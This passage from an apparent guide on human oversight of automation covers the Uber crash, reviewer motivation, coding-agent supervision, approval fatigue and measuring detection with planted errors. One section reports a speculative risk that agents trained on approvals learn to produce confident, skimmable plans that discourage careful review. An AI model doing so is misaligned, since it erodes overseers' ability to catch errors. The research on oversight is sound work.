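Uber's management made the monitoring job harder. About five months before the crash, the company cut the operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had recorded events on a laptop, and the NTSB noted that this person could also spot hazards and remind the driver of their responsibilities. A camera faced the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, so managers had reason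 to know that the problem went beyond one person. The operator in the crash had received a performance award in late 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Hancock's argument helps explain why disengagement in this job was foreseeable, though it does not excuse watching television at the wheel. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

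### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can separate the causes by looking at when performance gets worse. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues did this in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), a study of 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Participants judged whether each change the autopilot made followed a rule, and the wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers treated long waits as a cause of disengagement and time on the task as a cause of falling vigilance.

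Participants responded more slowly after longer waits, with a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest. Their eyes also moved less, with fewer and longer pauses on each part of the display. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and the pauses became shorter. Their responses did not get slower or less accurate over the session, so the evidence of falling vigilance comes only from their eyes. The researchers left out trials without a response, about a tenth of the total, which may have included the worst lapses. Eye movements predicted whether a response would be fast or slow at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too weak to judge one operator at one moment.

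The following signs come from separate studies, so a designer should treat them as leads to check against the particular job.

Boredom is the likely cause when operators respond slowly after quiet stretches but recover once events become frequent, and they may also report many unrelated thoughts. These operators need worthwhile activity connected with the system, perhaps through adaptive automation that returns some of the work to them. Alerts can also help some operators. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) compared four-hour sessions with and without alerts. The results suggest that alerts help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit people who can stay attentive without them.

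Overload produces the opposite pattern, in which most misses occur when several things happen at once. Performance improves when the designer removes a side task or makes the signals clearer. Complaints of strain don't prove overload, because people also find dull monitoring stressful. A low workload rating doesn't prove that the job is easy either. In the drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, participants rated the task as less demanding when their minds had wandered.

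When operators are fatigued, their performance depends more on how long they have been awake and on duty than on how much is happening. They blink longer and more often, and may stay slow even when they have more to do. Monotony can be tiring, so an operator may be both bored and fatigued. Sleep and shift records help to distinguish fatigue from boredom, as they did at Tempe. The remedy for fatigue is rest, through breaks, rotation or shorter shifts.

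An operator who trusts the machine too much may be wide awake but busy with something else. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which people detected fewer failures of an automated system when they also had manual tasks than when monitoring was their only job. A designer can ask operators how often and in what situations the system fails, and compare their answers with the logs. Operators who underestimate the failures need to see examples of them. If operators estimate the failures accurately and still don't watch, more examples will change little, and the designer should look at what operators gain from watching.

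## Finding the causes of lost motivation when AI does the work and people review it

Reviewing an AI's work can keep people busy all day and still bore them. For example, a case worker who used to investigate benefit claims and write the decision letters might now approve 60 AI drafts a day. Her job has lost the parts she found rewarding, and a designer has to work out which parts those were. Giving her more to do would not help, because she isn't sitting idle waiting for a rare event.

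### Scoring a job before and after automation

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five characteristics make a job motivating:

- skill variety, the range of abilities a person uses;
- task identity, whether the person completes a whole piece of work;
- task significance, how much the work matters to other people;
- autonomy, how freely the person decides how to do the work;
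- feedback, how clearly the person can see how well they have done.

The idea behind the list is that people find work rewarding when they learn that they personally did well at something they care about. The first three characteristics give them reasons to care, autonomy makes the result theirs, and feedback tells them how it went. Hackman and Oldham combined ratings from 1 to 7 into one score:

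score = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose the case worker rates her old job 6, 5, 6, 5 and 5, in the order of the list. The score is 17/3 × 5 × 5, or about 142. She rates the new job 2, 2, 6, 3 and 2, which gives 10/3 × 3 × 2 = 20. Significance is unchanged because whether a family can pay its rent still depends on the letters. Variety fell by four points because she no longer investigates or writes. Identity fell by three because she sees only the last step of each case. Feedback also fell by three because she seldom learns whether a letter she approved was right. The tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant for three months had a similar complaint. Autonomy fell by two because she can accept or reject a draft but can't choose how to handle the claim.

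By the same formula, feedback is the first thing to fix. Restoring it alone to its old level would raise the score to 50, compared with about 33 for autonomy alone and 28 for variety alone. But this ranking depends on multiplying the ratings, and tests of the model have generally found that adding the five ratings predicts job satisfaction at least as well. With addition, the total falls from 27 to 15, and restoring variety helps most. A designer therefore learns more from the five separate ratings than from the score. The drop from 142 to 20 also doesn't mean that six-sevenths of the motivation has gone, because a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero.

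### Going back to unaided work

Some of the loss may appear only when people stop using the AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Participants did office tasks, such as writing Facebook posts, drafting emails and brainstorming, with or without generative AI. The researchers then looked at how participants got on with a different task alone.

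AI improved the first piece of work, making performance reviews longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails warmer. The improvement did not carry over to the task people did alone. According to the researchers' article for managers, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* (2025), intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% on average when people moved from AI-assisted to unaided work. Both stayed fairly steady among people who worked without AI throughout.

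Working with AI had lowered people's sense of control, and doing the next task alone restored it, but they still found the work less enjoyable. This is compatible with self-determination theory, because autonomy supports intrinsic motivation only when the activity holds some interest. Writing an email from scratch may seem tedious to someone who has just watched an AI write most of one in seconds.

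Wu and colleagues suggest that AI removes the demanding parts that make work stimulating. That could explain why AI-assisted work feels unfulfilling, but the drop in motivation appeared on the next task, which people did entirely themselves. A contrast between the two tasks fits the timing better. The first task may also have been unusually pleasant, in which case the drop was partly a return to normal. If so, the finding applies mainly to jobs where people switch between the two kinds of work, such as when an AI drafts the routine letters and a person writes the difficult ones, rather than to jobs where people review drafts all day.

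Short online tasks cannot show whether the drop lasts until the next morning, builds up over months or fades as people get used to switching. The participants also had no clients or colleagues who depended on the result, and they were producing something with an AI rather than checking its output for errors.

### Copying and collaborating

How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues (2026) recruited about 270 professionals from human resources, communications and management and gave each two writing tasks from their own field. In the first task, some wrote without AI, some used it to develop their own ideas, and others copied and pasted its answers. Everyone did the second task without AI.

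Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that after the first task, people who had copied from AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than people who had written their own. They were also nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work unaided, and found it nearly 10% less meaningful. Confidence and meaning stayed low after the second task. People who had developed their own ideas with AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had worked without it.

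Copying the AI's text raised people's enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29% compared with unaided writing. Both fell sharply when they had to write for themselves, and their satisfaction ended up 21% lower than that of people who had never used the AI. This difference between the groups is better evidence of a real loss than a drop from one task to the next, because both groups were doing the same unaided work. Since people enjoyed the work more while copying, a manager who asks staff in the first week whether they like a new AI system may get a misleadingly good answer.

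The experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, and people copied because the researchers told them to. A follow-up survey found similar patterns in real work beyond writing, but people who already find a task pointless may be more likely to copy. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 participants, also found that AI use reduced meaning and ownership, though less so among people with high job satisfaction.

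Lee and colleagues found no loss from collaboration, but Wu and colleagues did. The results may not conflict, because "collaboration" can mean anything from asking for comments to accepting a complete draft, and the experiments measured different things. For example, a person might still feel capable of writing emails and think they matter, but find the next one dull.

### Leading the work or approving it

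Someone who copies an AI's text makes no decisions about it, while a reviewer at least decides whether to accept it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested whether that final say is enough. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. On the second day, they randomly assigned the students to three ways of working:

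- The AI came up with the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only confirm or reject them.
- The student came up with the ideas and outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing, subject to the student's approval.
- The student and the AI worked together from start to finish.

Students who could only confirm or reject the AI's work were less satisfied than both other groups. Between the two days, the overall quality of their stories changed less favourably than that of students who worked with the AI throughout, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. All three groups took about the same time, so only reviewing the AI's work did not make students faster. Students who had written well without AI did worse when they could only confirm or reject than when they helped with the planning, perhaps because they could not use their skill.

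Hosanagar and Ahn deliberately told students in the approval role not to offer any ideas of their own, a restriction few real jobs impose. They also used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and a newer one would probably write better stories. But a newer model would not give approvers more to decide, so they may still be less satisfied even if the quality of the stories no longer suffers.

People can feel that work is theirs without doing all of it by hand. In the survey for *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents compared an AI-assisted task they felt they owned with one they did not. They attributed the difference to who had led the process. 42% were certain they could have done the high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the low-ownership one. A reviewer who makes the decisions that shape the work might therefore feel ownership of it, even if they couldn't have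 done it without AI.

### Which parts of work AI is likely to take

This would matter little if AI took over only chores. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers in the United States about 171 tasks they might do in their jobs. Workers rated how much each task gave them freedom, made them happy, needed new ideas or existed only to satisfy bureaucracy. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to simulate workers' ratings of 10,131 tasks. They used an index based on patents to compare computer-based tasks that AI is likely to perform or speed up with tasks it is less likely to affect.

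The tasks more open to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the others depended more on emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person. Six of the seven differences held up when the researchers repeated the analysis with human ratings only. The difference in the need for new ideas or creativity did not, so that result depends on the simulated ratings. The patent index also shows which tasks AI could affect, not which ones employers have handed over. A designer who speeds up the tedious half of a creative task could make the task more enjoyable.

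Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers which traits they would give an AI system for such tasks. The developers favoured systems that were polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Workers often saw the developers' choices as causing delay or rigidity.

Automating easy tasks can also cause trouble, because even tasks with little variety or significance can give people a rest from harder work. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe earlier research on a customer service team whose simple requests went to an automated system. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support they now gave customers, but they missed the breaks that simple requests had given them and found the remaining work burdensome.

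### Studies that found no loss or a gain

Several studies link AI with higher motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students' motivation rose with AI-assisted teaching. Quick, personal feedback may make students feel more competent, but they are trying to learn, whereas a reviewer has to vouch for someone else's output. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links employees' work with AI to motivation through a sense of meaningful work and confidence in their own creativity.

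Findings within the same group can also be mixed. *When does working with AI empower or entrap university faculty?* links university teachers' involvement with AI to both harmonious and obsessive passion. People with harmonious passion freely take up an activity and fit it into the rest of their lives. Obsessive passion makes them feel compelled to keep at it. This distinction resembles that between autonomous and controlled motivation, and it suggests that heavy use of an AI is not in itself a good sign. The study reports associations, so it cannot show that AI caused either kind of passion.

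Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment with an unusual arrangement, in which an AI handed part of a task to people to do themselves. The experiment found that this made them feel more capable and, as a result, more satisfied, whether or not they knew that an AI was delegating to them.

Expectations vary by occupation too. In early 2024 Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people in information technology, healthcare and service jobs. The technology and healthcare workers expected AI to improve their working hours but lower their social image, because others would assume AI did most of the work. The service workers, who included waiters and a cook, did not expect better hours but thought working with AI would raise their standing. Most of the service and healthcare workers had little experience of AI in their jobs, so their expectations were guesses.

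The gains and losses in motivation come from different ways of working with AI. Losses are clearest where people copy or merely approve AI output, and gains or steady motivation are more common where they still shape the work. It is less certain how much of the loss comes from AI itself, because most of these experiments compare using AI with working alone, and a human helper might have had the same effect. Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, registered an experiment that could separate the effect of AI from that of having any helper, by asking people to design book covers with either another person or ChatGPT.

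### Developers who oversee coding agents

Software developers now do a demanding kind of review when they give tasks to AI agents, systems that plan their own steps and carry them out by editing files and running commands. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they controlled these agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely monitored the agent while it worked.

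Planning preserved much of what makes programming interesting. Developers chose the design, broke the problem into parts and argued with the agent about its proposals. One developer wrote the crucial piece of code by hand when the agent repeatedly misunderstood what was needed.

Developers got less from reviewing the code than from planning it. They felt distant from code they had not written, and one compared reading it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. In Hackman and Oldham's terms, planning still provides task identity, but review provides little.

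Developers coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were on unfamiliar ground. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of material, not as laziness. In the earlier checking model, each shortcut makes a check less effort, so people are more willing to do it. But it can also lower the chance of finding an error, for example when the agent has written the tests as well as the code. One developer still read every line because colleagues relied on them to explain in meetings exactly how the code worked. Having to answer to other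 people gave this developer a reason to understand the code whether or not they found a mistake.

The interviews did not measure motivation, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring easy to skip. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents also worried about losing their understanding of the code.

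*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 43 software engineering students on a semester-long team project. Some students let AI make design decisions and then write code that they could no longer evaluate. When something broke, they could not fix it themselves, so they relied on the AI even more. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and disconnected from their work. Cassee and colleagues suggest that deadlines outside the students' control reduced their autonomy, and that working beside an AI that seemed more knowledgeable made them feel less competent.

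Other students kept or regained their judgement. They learned the underlying technology, edited the AI's plans before it wrote any code, and had it work in small steps that they could test. Looser deadlines and lessons on working with AI seem to have helped. The study had no comparison group, and students are still acquiring skills that professionals already have. But it suggests that one way to diagnose a review job is to ask whether the reviewer could explain and repair what they have just approved. If not, encouraging them to take pride in the work is unlikely to achieve much.

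### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before they run a command. People who answer these requests repeatedly tend to stop paying close attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests.

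That rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. A study with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence, because it replaced the real command in one request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

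Fatigue can explain only part of this failure. About 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early, before they had much time to get tired, approved it. Some may not have understood it. Others may have assumed that requests were harmless, or thought nothing was at stake in a test environment that contained none of their own work. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The untimed test with known errors suggested earlier would identify people who cannot recognise a dangerous command, and a break would do little to help them.

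Claude Code users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those the agent submits for approval. A plan gives people a chance to shape the work, which may make it more worth reading than repeated requests to run commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates are not comparable measures of attention.

Fewer approvals can also reflect a change in how someone supervises. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience while interruptions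 did not increase much. These users have swapped step-by-step approval for something closer to live monitoring, though the figures do not measure how closely they watch between interruptions.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim than approval fatigue. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising AI agents wears away the abilities that good supervision needs. The argument has four steps:

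1. To oversee an agent well, people need critical judgement, an up-to-date picture of what it is doing, and skill in the underlying work.
2. They maintain these abilities by using them, and agents leave them fewer occasions to do so.
3. As the abilities weaken, people rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. Such plans make careful review even less likely.

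The early steps extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI agents. The feedback loop in the last step is a newer and more speculative risk. It is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not document an agent going through the whole loop.

Their slogan also overstates the evidence. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions, not people whose job is to supervise it. The professionals who developed their own ideas with AI kept their confidence, at least for half an hour, and some of the software students recovered their judgement during the semester. The decline seems to depend on how much of the underlying work people still do. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues list are consistent with this, since they include regular practice without AI.

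Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise during a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experienced Claude Code users seem to have adapted in some way, but a change of habit does not show that they catch more errors.

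Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need judgement to evaluate an explanation, and that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust. Better displays also don't help someone who has been approving requests for too long or doesn't know the work. This fits the dangerous-command test, in which most people approved the command even though the information was on the screen.

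Mitchell and colleagues address the remaining objection, that oversight will become unnecessary as developers make AI systems behave more as people intend. They reply that this relies on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They add that training on people's ratings cannot be a complete solution if the raters are tired or inattentive.

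## Measuring motivation and engagement

To find out whether a redesign has helped, a designer needs measurements from before it as well as after, because operators may remember the old job differently once they have an opinion of the new one. A single measure won't be enough. An operator may enjoy the work and still miss failures, or catch them and hate the job. A basic plan could look like this:

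| Question | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators want to do the task, and why? | Short motivation questionnaire | Right after an ordinary shift, several times before and after the redesign |
| What does the job give them? | Work design and need-satisfaction questionnaires | About once a month |
| Where is their attention? | Thought probes, and eye tracking if the work is visual | A few sample sessions |
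| How do they review? | System logs | Throughout, reported by group |
| Do they catch failures? | Planted test items and expert rereading | Throughout |

### Questionnaires

The *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022) has 45 statements about an activity, which people rate from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). The statements form seven subscales, and only the one for interest and enjoyment measures intrinsic motivation. That subscale includes "This activity was fun to do" and "I thought this was a boring activity". The designer subtracts the rating for each negative statement from 8, then averages all the ratings in the subscale.

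The subscale for value and usefulness may matter more for supervisory work than the one for enjoyment. Its statements, such as "I think this is an important activity", are closer to identified regulation. Suppose a control-room operator rates three statements about enjoyment 3, 2 and 3, and one about boredom 6. The boredom rating is reverse-scored, so the 6 becomes a 2 and her average is 2.5. If she rates four statements about value 6, 6, 5 and 7, that average is 6. She finds the watching dull but accepts its purpose, which a single combined score of 4.25 would not show.

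Two other subscales measure perceived choice ("I felt like I had to do this", reverse-scored) and pressure. Designers can replace "this activity" in the statements with "checking the AI's drafts" and use only the subscales they need. Four statements per subscale are usually enough. Using only one is less reliable.

The statements are so direct that people can easily tell what they measure and give the answer they think their manager wants. Even in research, ratings of interest or effort often correlate at only about 0.4 with the matching behaviour.

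A work design questionnaire measures features of the job rather than the person's reasons for doing it. Faas and colleagues adapted one for tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant. Its 14 statements follow the SMART model, in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery, and is autonomous, relational and tolerable. For example, tutors rated whether the task "requires a variety of skills" and whether it gave them information about their performance. They also rated their whole tutoring job on the same statements, which helps separate dislike of the oversight from dislike of the job.

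The tutors' ratings did not always match what they said. In workshops they called the oversight boring and tedious, yet their ratings showed no clear difference in stimulation between oversight and tutoring. This may be because the statements they rated cover thinking, problem-solving and skills, which a repetitive task can still demand. Tutors also welcomed a new feature for sharing interesting conversations with each other, but only one then rated the task as more relational than before, while the others' ratings stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspect that the feature made tutors notice how much contact was still missing. A rating can therefore stay flat or fall after a real improvement, and a few open questions or interviews help explain why.

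Need-satisfaction scales cover the three basic needs. Faas and colleagues used one about life in general, with statements such as "Often, I do not feel very competent". Scores showed no clear change over the semester, which is unsurprising because there were only eight participants and the oversight task was a small part of their week. A statement about the task itself, such as "I feel competent when I review the AI's work", would be more likely to pick up the effect of a redesign.

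Task-engagement scales measure how energetic, motivated and focused people feel in a particular session. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire measures this before and after a task, along with distress and worry. The better-known Utrecht Work Engagement Scale uses statements about the job as a whole, such as "I am enthusiastic about my job", so it can miss a change in engagement with one supervisory task.

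Questionnaires about attitudes to automation are a poor substitute for watching what people do. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, tested ten new questionnaire statements on 475 people online. People with more favourable attitudes to monitoring were less complacent, judged by how often they said they would check a machine in imagined situations (a correlation of 0.42). The study did not observe anyone monitoring a real system, so employers shouldn't use such a scale to select operators.

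### Thought probes

A thought probe interrupts people with a question about what they were just thinking. *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2021) used probes about every two minutes while 18 people supervised a simulated drone for 55 minutes. The question was "When this questionnaire appeared, where was your attention directed?" Participants could choose the task, something related to it, something unrelated, or an external distraction. Without the option for related thoughts, people who were worrying about their performance might report that their minds had wandered off the task.

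Even after being given examples, one participant only partly understood the difference between related and unrelated thoughts, and the researchers had to discard the data. Designers should therefore try the question on a few operators first.

Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, found that people reported more mind wandering when probes came further apart. If a designer probes every two minutes before a redesign and every ten minutes afterwards, attention may seem to have got worse when it hasn't. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* adds that the wording of probes and people's reactions to their own errors can affect reports. An operator who has just noticed a mistake may assume they were daydreaming.

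A probe may also restore the attention of an operator whose mind is wandering, so it is safer to use probes in sample sessions separate from those that measure detection.

### Looking without acting

Eye tracking records where people look without interrupting them, but people can look straight at a danger and fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed this on a test track. In one part of the research, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The researchers had explained the car's limitations and the driver's duty to intervene, and drivers received reminders if they looked away too much.

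The automated car followed another vehicle, which swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The automated car did not brake or give a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) compared the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel with the 46 who did not, and found that the rule did not make drivers respond earlier. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, and almost all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They gave these answers after the crash, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. The drivers also knew they were in a test with a safety driver on board, so the 28% crash rate is not an estimate for real roads.

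An eye tracker would have recorded many of these drivers as attentive just before they crashed, but they did not understand that they had to act. A designer can test for this understanding in a simulator by pausing before a failure and asking the operator what the system will do next and what they would do themselves. This can identify an operator who correctly describes the obstacle but wrongly expects the car to steer around it, a mistake that gaze data cannot reveal.

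Gaze patterns over a longer period can still be useful. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, if their gaze stayed unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or if they were slow to respond to reminders. An algorithm that combined these signs very accurately identified the drivers who crashed. It would need testing on new drivers and other roads before an employer relied on it.

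Eye tracking is also easier to interpret when little on the display is moving, because movement attracts the eyes automatically. In their autopilot study, Ficarella and colleagues analysed the four seconds before each event, when only small background changes were visible. This gave them a better measure of where people chose to look.

### The EEG engagement index

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers divide the signal into frequency bands and calculate the power in each. *AttentivU*, a paper about a headset that tracks engagement during learning, gives a widely used index:

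E = β ÷ (α + θ)

Here θ is the power between 4 and 7 Hz, α between 7 and 11 Hz, and β between 11 and 20 Hz. The index is based on the assumption that beta power rises with mental activity, while alpha and theta power rise as people become less alert. If β is 6, α is 8 and θ is 4, the index is 0.5. If α then rises to 12, the index falls to 0.375.

Some evidence from supervisory work supports this assumption. In the drone study, Gouraud and colleagues found more alpha activity towards the back of the head when people reported thoughts unrelated to the task. They did not find this increase when people reported thoughts related to the task, such as worries about performance.

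The index also responds to workload, which is a more serious weakness. *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance*, a systematic review, reports that the index falls during vigilance tasks but also rises with task load. A redesign that only gives operators more work could therefore appear to make them more engaged. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* describes a study in real aircraft in which the index was higher in difficult flying conditions, yet people missed more of the sounds they were meant to detect. They may have been so absorbed in flying that they had little attention left for anything else.

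Researchers don't agree on one formula for an engagement index either. *Assessment of the Psycho-Emotional State Induced by Open-Skill Sport Activity* compares 37 indexes in people who rested and then played table tennis. Most of the indexes changed, but an operator whose attention drifts changes far less than someone who goes from resting to playing a sport. Movement also distorts the signal. Gouraud and colleagues had to exclude one participant who tapped a foot, clenched their jaw and moved their arms.

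EEG is better suited to comparing two interfaces in a laboratory than to routine use at work. Some researchers have also used an EEG index to trigger a handover of control, which requires a much more reliable index than comparing group averages does.

### Behaviour in the logs

Most review software already records when an operator opens a case, what they look at and what they decide. These records require no extra effort from operators, but each one can be interpreted in several ways.

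Review time is most useful when compared with the difficulty of the case. Experts can rate a sample of cases as easy or hard without seeing how long the reviewer took. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on easy cases and two minutes on hard ones is adjusting their effort, while one who spends 25 seconds on every case may not be reading the hard ones properly. However, an experienced reviewer may recognise a hard case quickly, and the recorded time includes any breaks taken while a case is open.

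When operators seek more information, such as by opening the source documents or asking a colleague, it suggests that they are forming their own view. They may do this less often without being less engaged, for example if a new interface puts the key document on the first screen and they no longer need to open it.

How often reviewers disagree with the AI is even easier to misread. Suppose reviewers reject 6% of an AI's drafts before an upgrade and 3% afterwards, and that every rejection is correct. If the AI's error rate fell from 8% to 4%, the reviewers caught 75% of the errors both times. If the error rate stayed at 8%, the share they caught fell from 75% to 37.5%. The designer cannot tell which happened without an independent estimate of the AI's error rate, for example from experts who review a random sample of drafts.

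People may also agree with the AI because they saw its answer before forming their own, an effect Mitchell and colleagues describe as anchoring. To measure this, a designer can hide the AI's answer in a small random sample of cases. If reviewers reach the AI's conclusion 80% of the time when they cannot see it and 98% when they can, they are probably deferring to it. Some of that deference may be justified, so the designer should also check which answers were right.

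Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by seeing whether people continue an activity when they are free to stop. A workplace might record how often tutors who have to review five conversations a week choose to review a sixth. But the documentation for the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* describes an experiment in which people persisted because their self-esteem was at stake, and their persistence did not match their reported interest. The documentation recommends inferring intrinsic motivation only when free-choice behaviour and reported interest correlate.

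### Planted test items

Unlike these measures, planted test items show directly whether operators catch failures, because the designer knows where the errors are. The items could be past mistakes by the AI, placed among ordinary outputs. If an operator approves one, the software must stop it from taking effect.

Experts have to agree on what counts as an error before the designer plants one. Faas and colleagues studied tutors who sometimes treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as desirable in another, because nobody had set a clear standard. When the standard is unclear, that may be why a tutor "misses" a planted error.

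Suppose an operator catches 30 of 40 planted errors (75%). With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, which is too wide to conclude that this operator is worse than a colleague who catches 34 (85%).

To compare two versions of a job, the designer needs more items. A common target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the true detection rates are 75% and 85%, the number of items needed in each condition is approximately

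n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

or about 250. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take almost 1,100, because smaller differences are much harder to separate from chance.

These figures hold only if answers are independent, but answers from the same operator tend to resemble each other. If each operator sees m items, and answers from the same operator have a correlation of ρ, the designer has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 items per operator and a modest correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, so each condition needs about 550 items, or 22 operators.

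Giving more items to fewer people may not solve the problem. With ten operators and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of items would provide only as much information as 200 independent ones (10 ÷ 0.05). Testing the same operators before and after a redesign helps because stable differences between people largely cancel out.

The designer should also count the correct outputs that operators reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 40 planted errors but be useless as a reviewer. The errors must also be equally difficult overall in both periods, so it is best to create one pool of items and divide it between the periods at random.

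Planting too many errors changes the behaviour the designer wants to measure. In the earlier checking model, an operator started checking when the error rate exceeded 3.75%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the designer plants errors in another 3% of outputs, the operator sees an error rate of about 4% and has a reason to check. Some organisations plant extra errors deliberately to keep people alert, but a designer who wants to measure normal performance should plant them sparingly.

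### Surveillance and gaming

Measurement can damage motivation. An operator who used to check carefully because the work mattered may start to feel that they are doing it because they are being watched. In self-determination theory, this is a shift from identified to external regulation. Continuous gaze tracking and EEG carry the greatest risk because they can reveal tiredness or distress unrelated to the redesign.

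Before collecting data, the employer should explain what it will record, why, and who will see it. Operators should know that some errors are planted, but not which ones. During a trial, managers should see only group results, and nobody should lose pay or face discipline because of an individual score. Forty items are also a poor basis for judging one person, as the interval of 60% to 86% shows. The employer can give operators their own results privately, but should do so in both groups of a trial, since feedback may itself improve detection.

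If scores affect pay or promotion, people have a reason to improve the score instead of the work. A minimum review time encourages them to leave cases open until the time is up, and a target for disagreeing with the system encourages them to reject outputs for trivial reasons. Colleagues may also warn each other about planted errors they recognise. Designers can make scores harder to game by using each planted error only once per team and by looking at how many errors people catch together with how many correct outputs they reject.

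An operator who checks at a sensible rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove carelessness. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers have often inferred complacency from missed failures, an inference some consider circular. The alternative is to compare how often an operator checks with how often they should.

### A trial that measures motivation and detection

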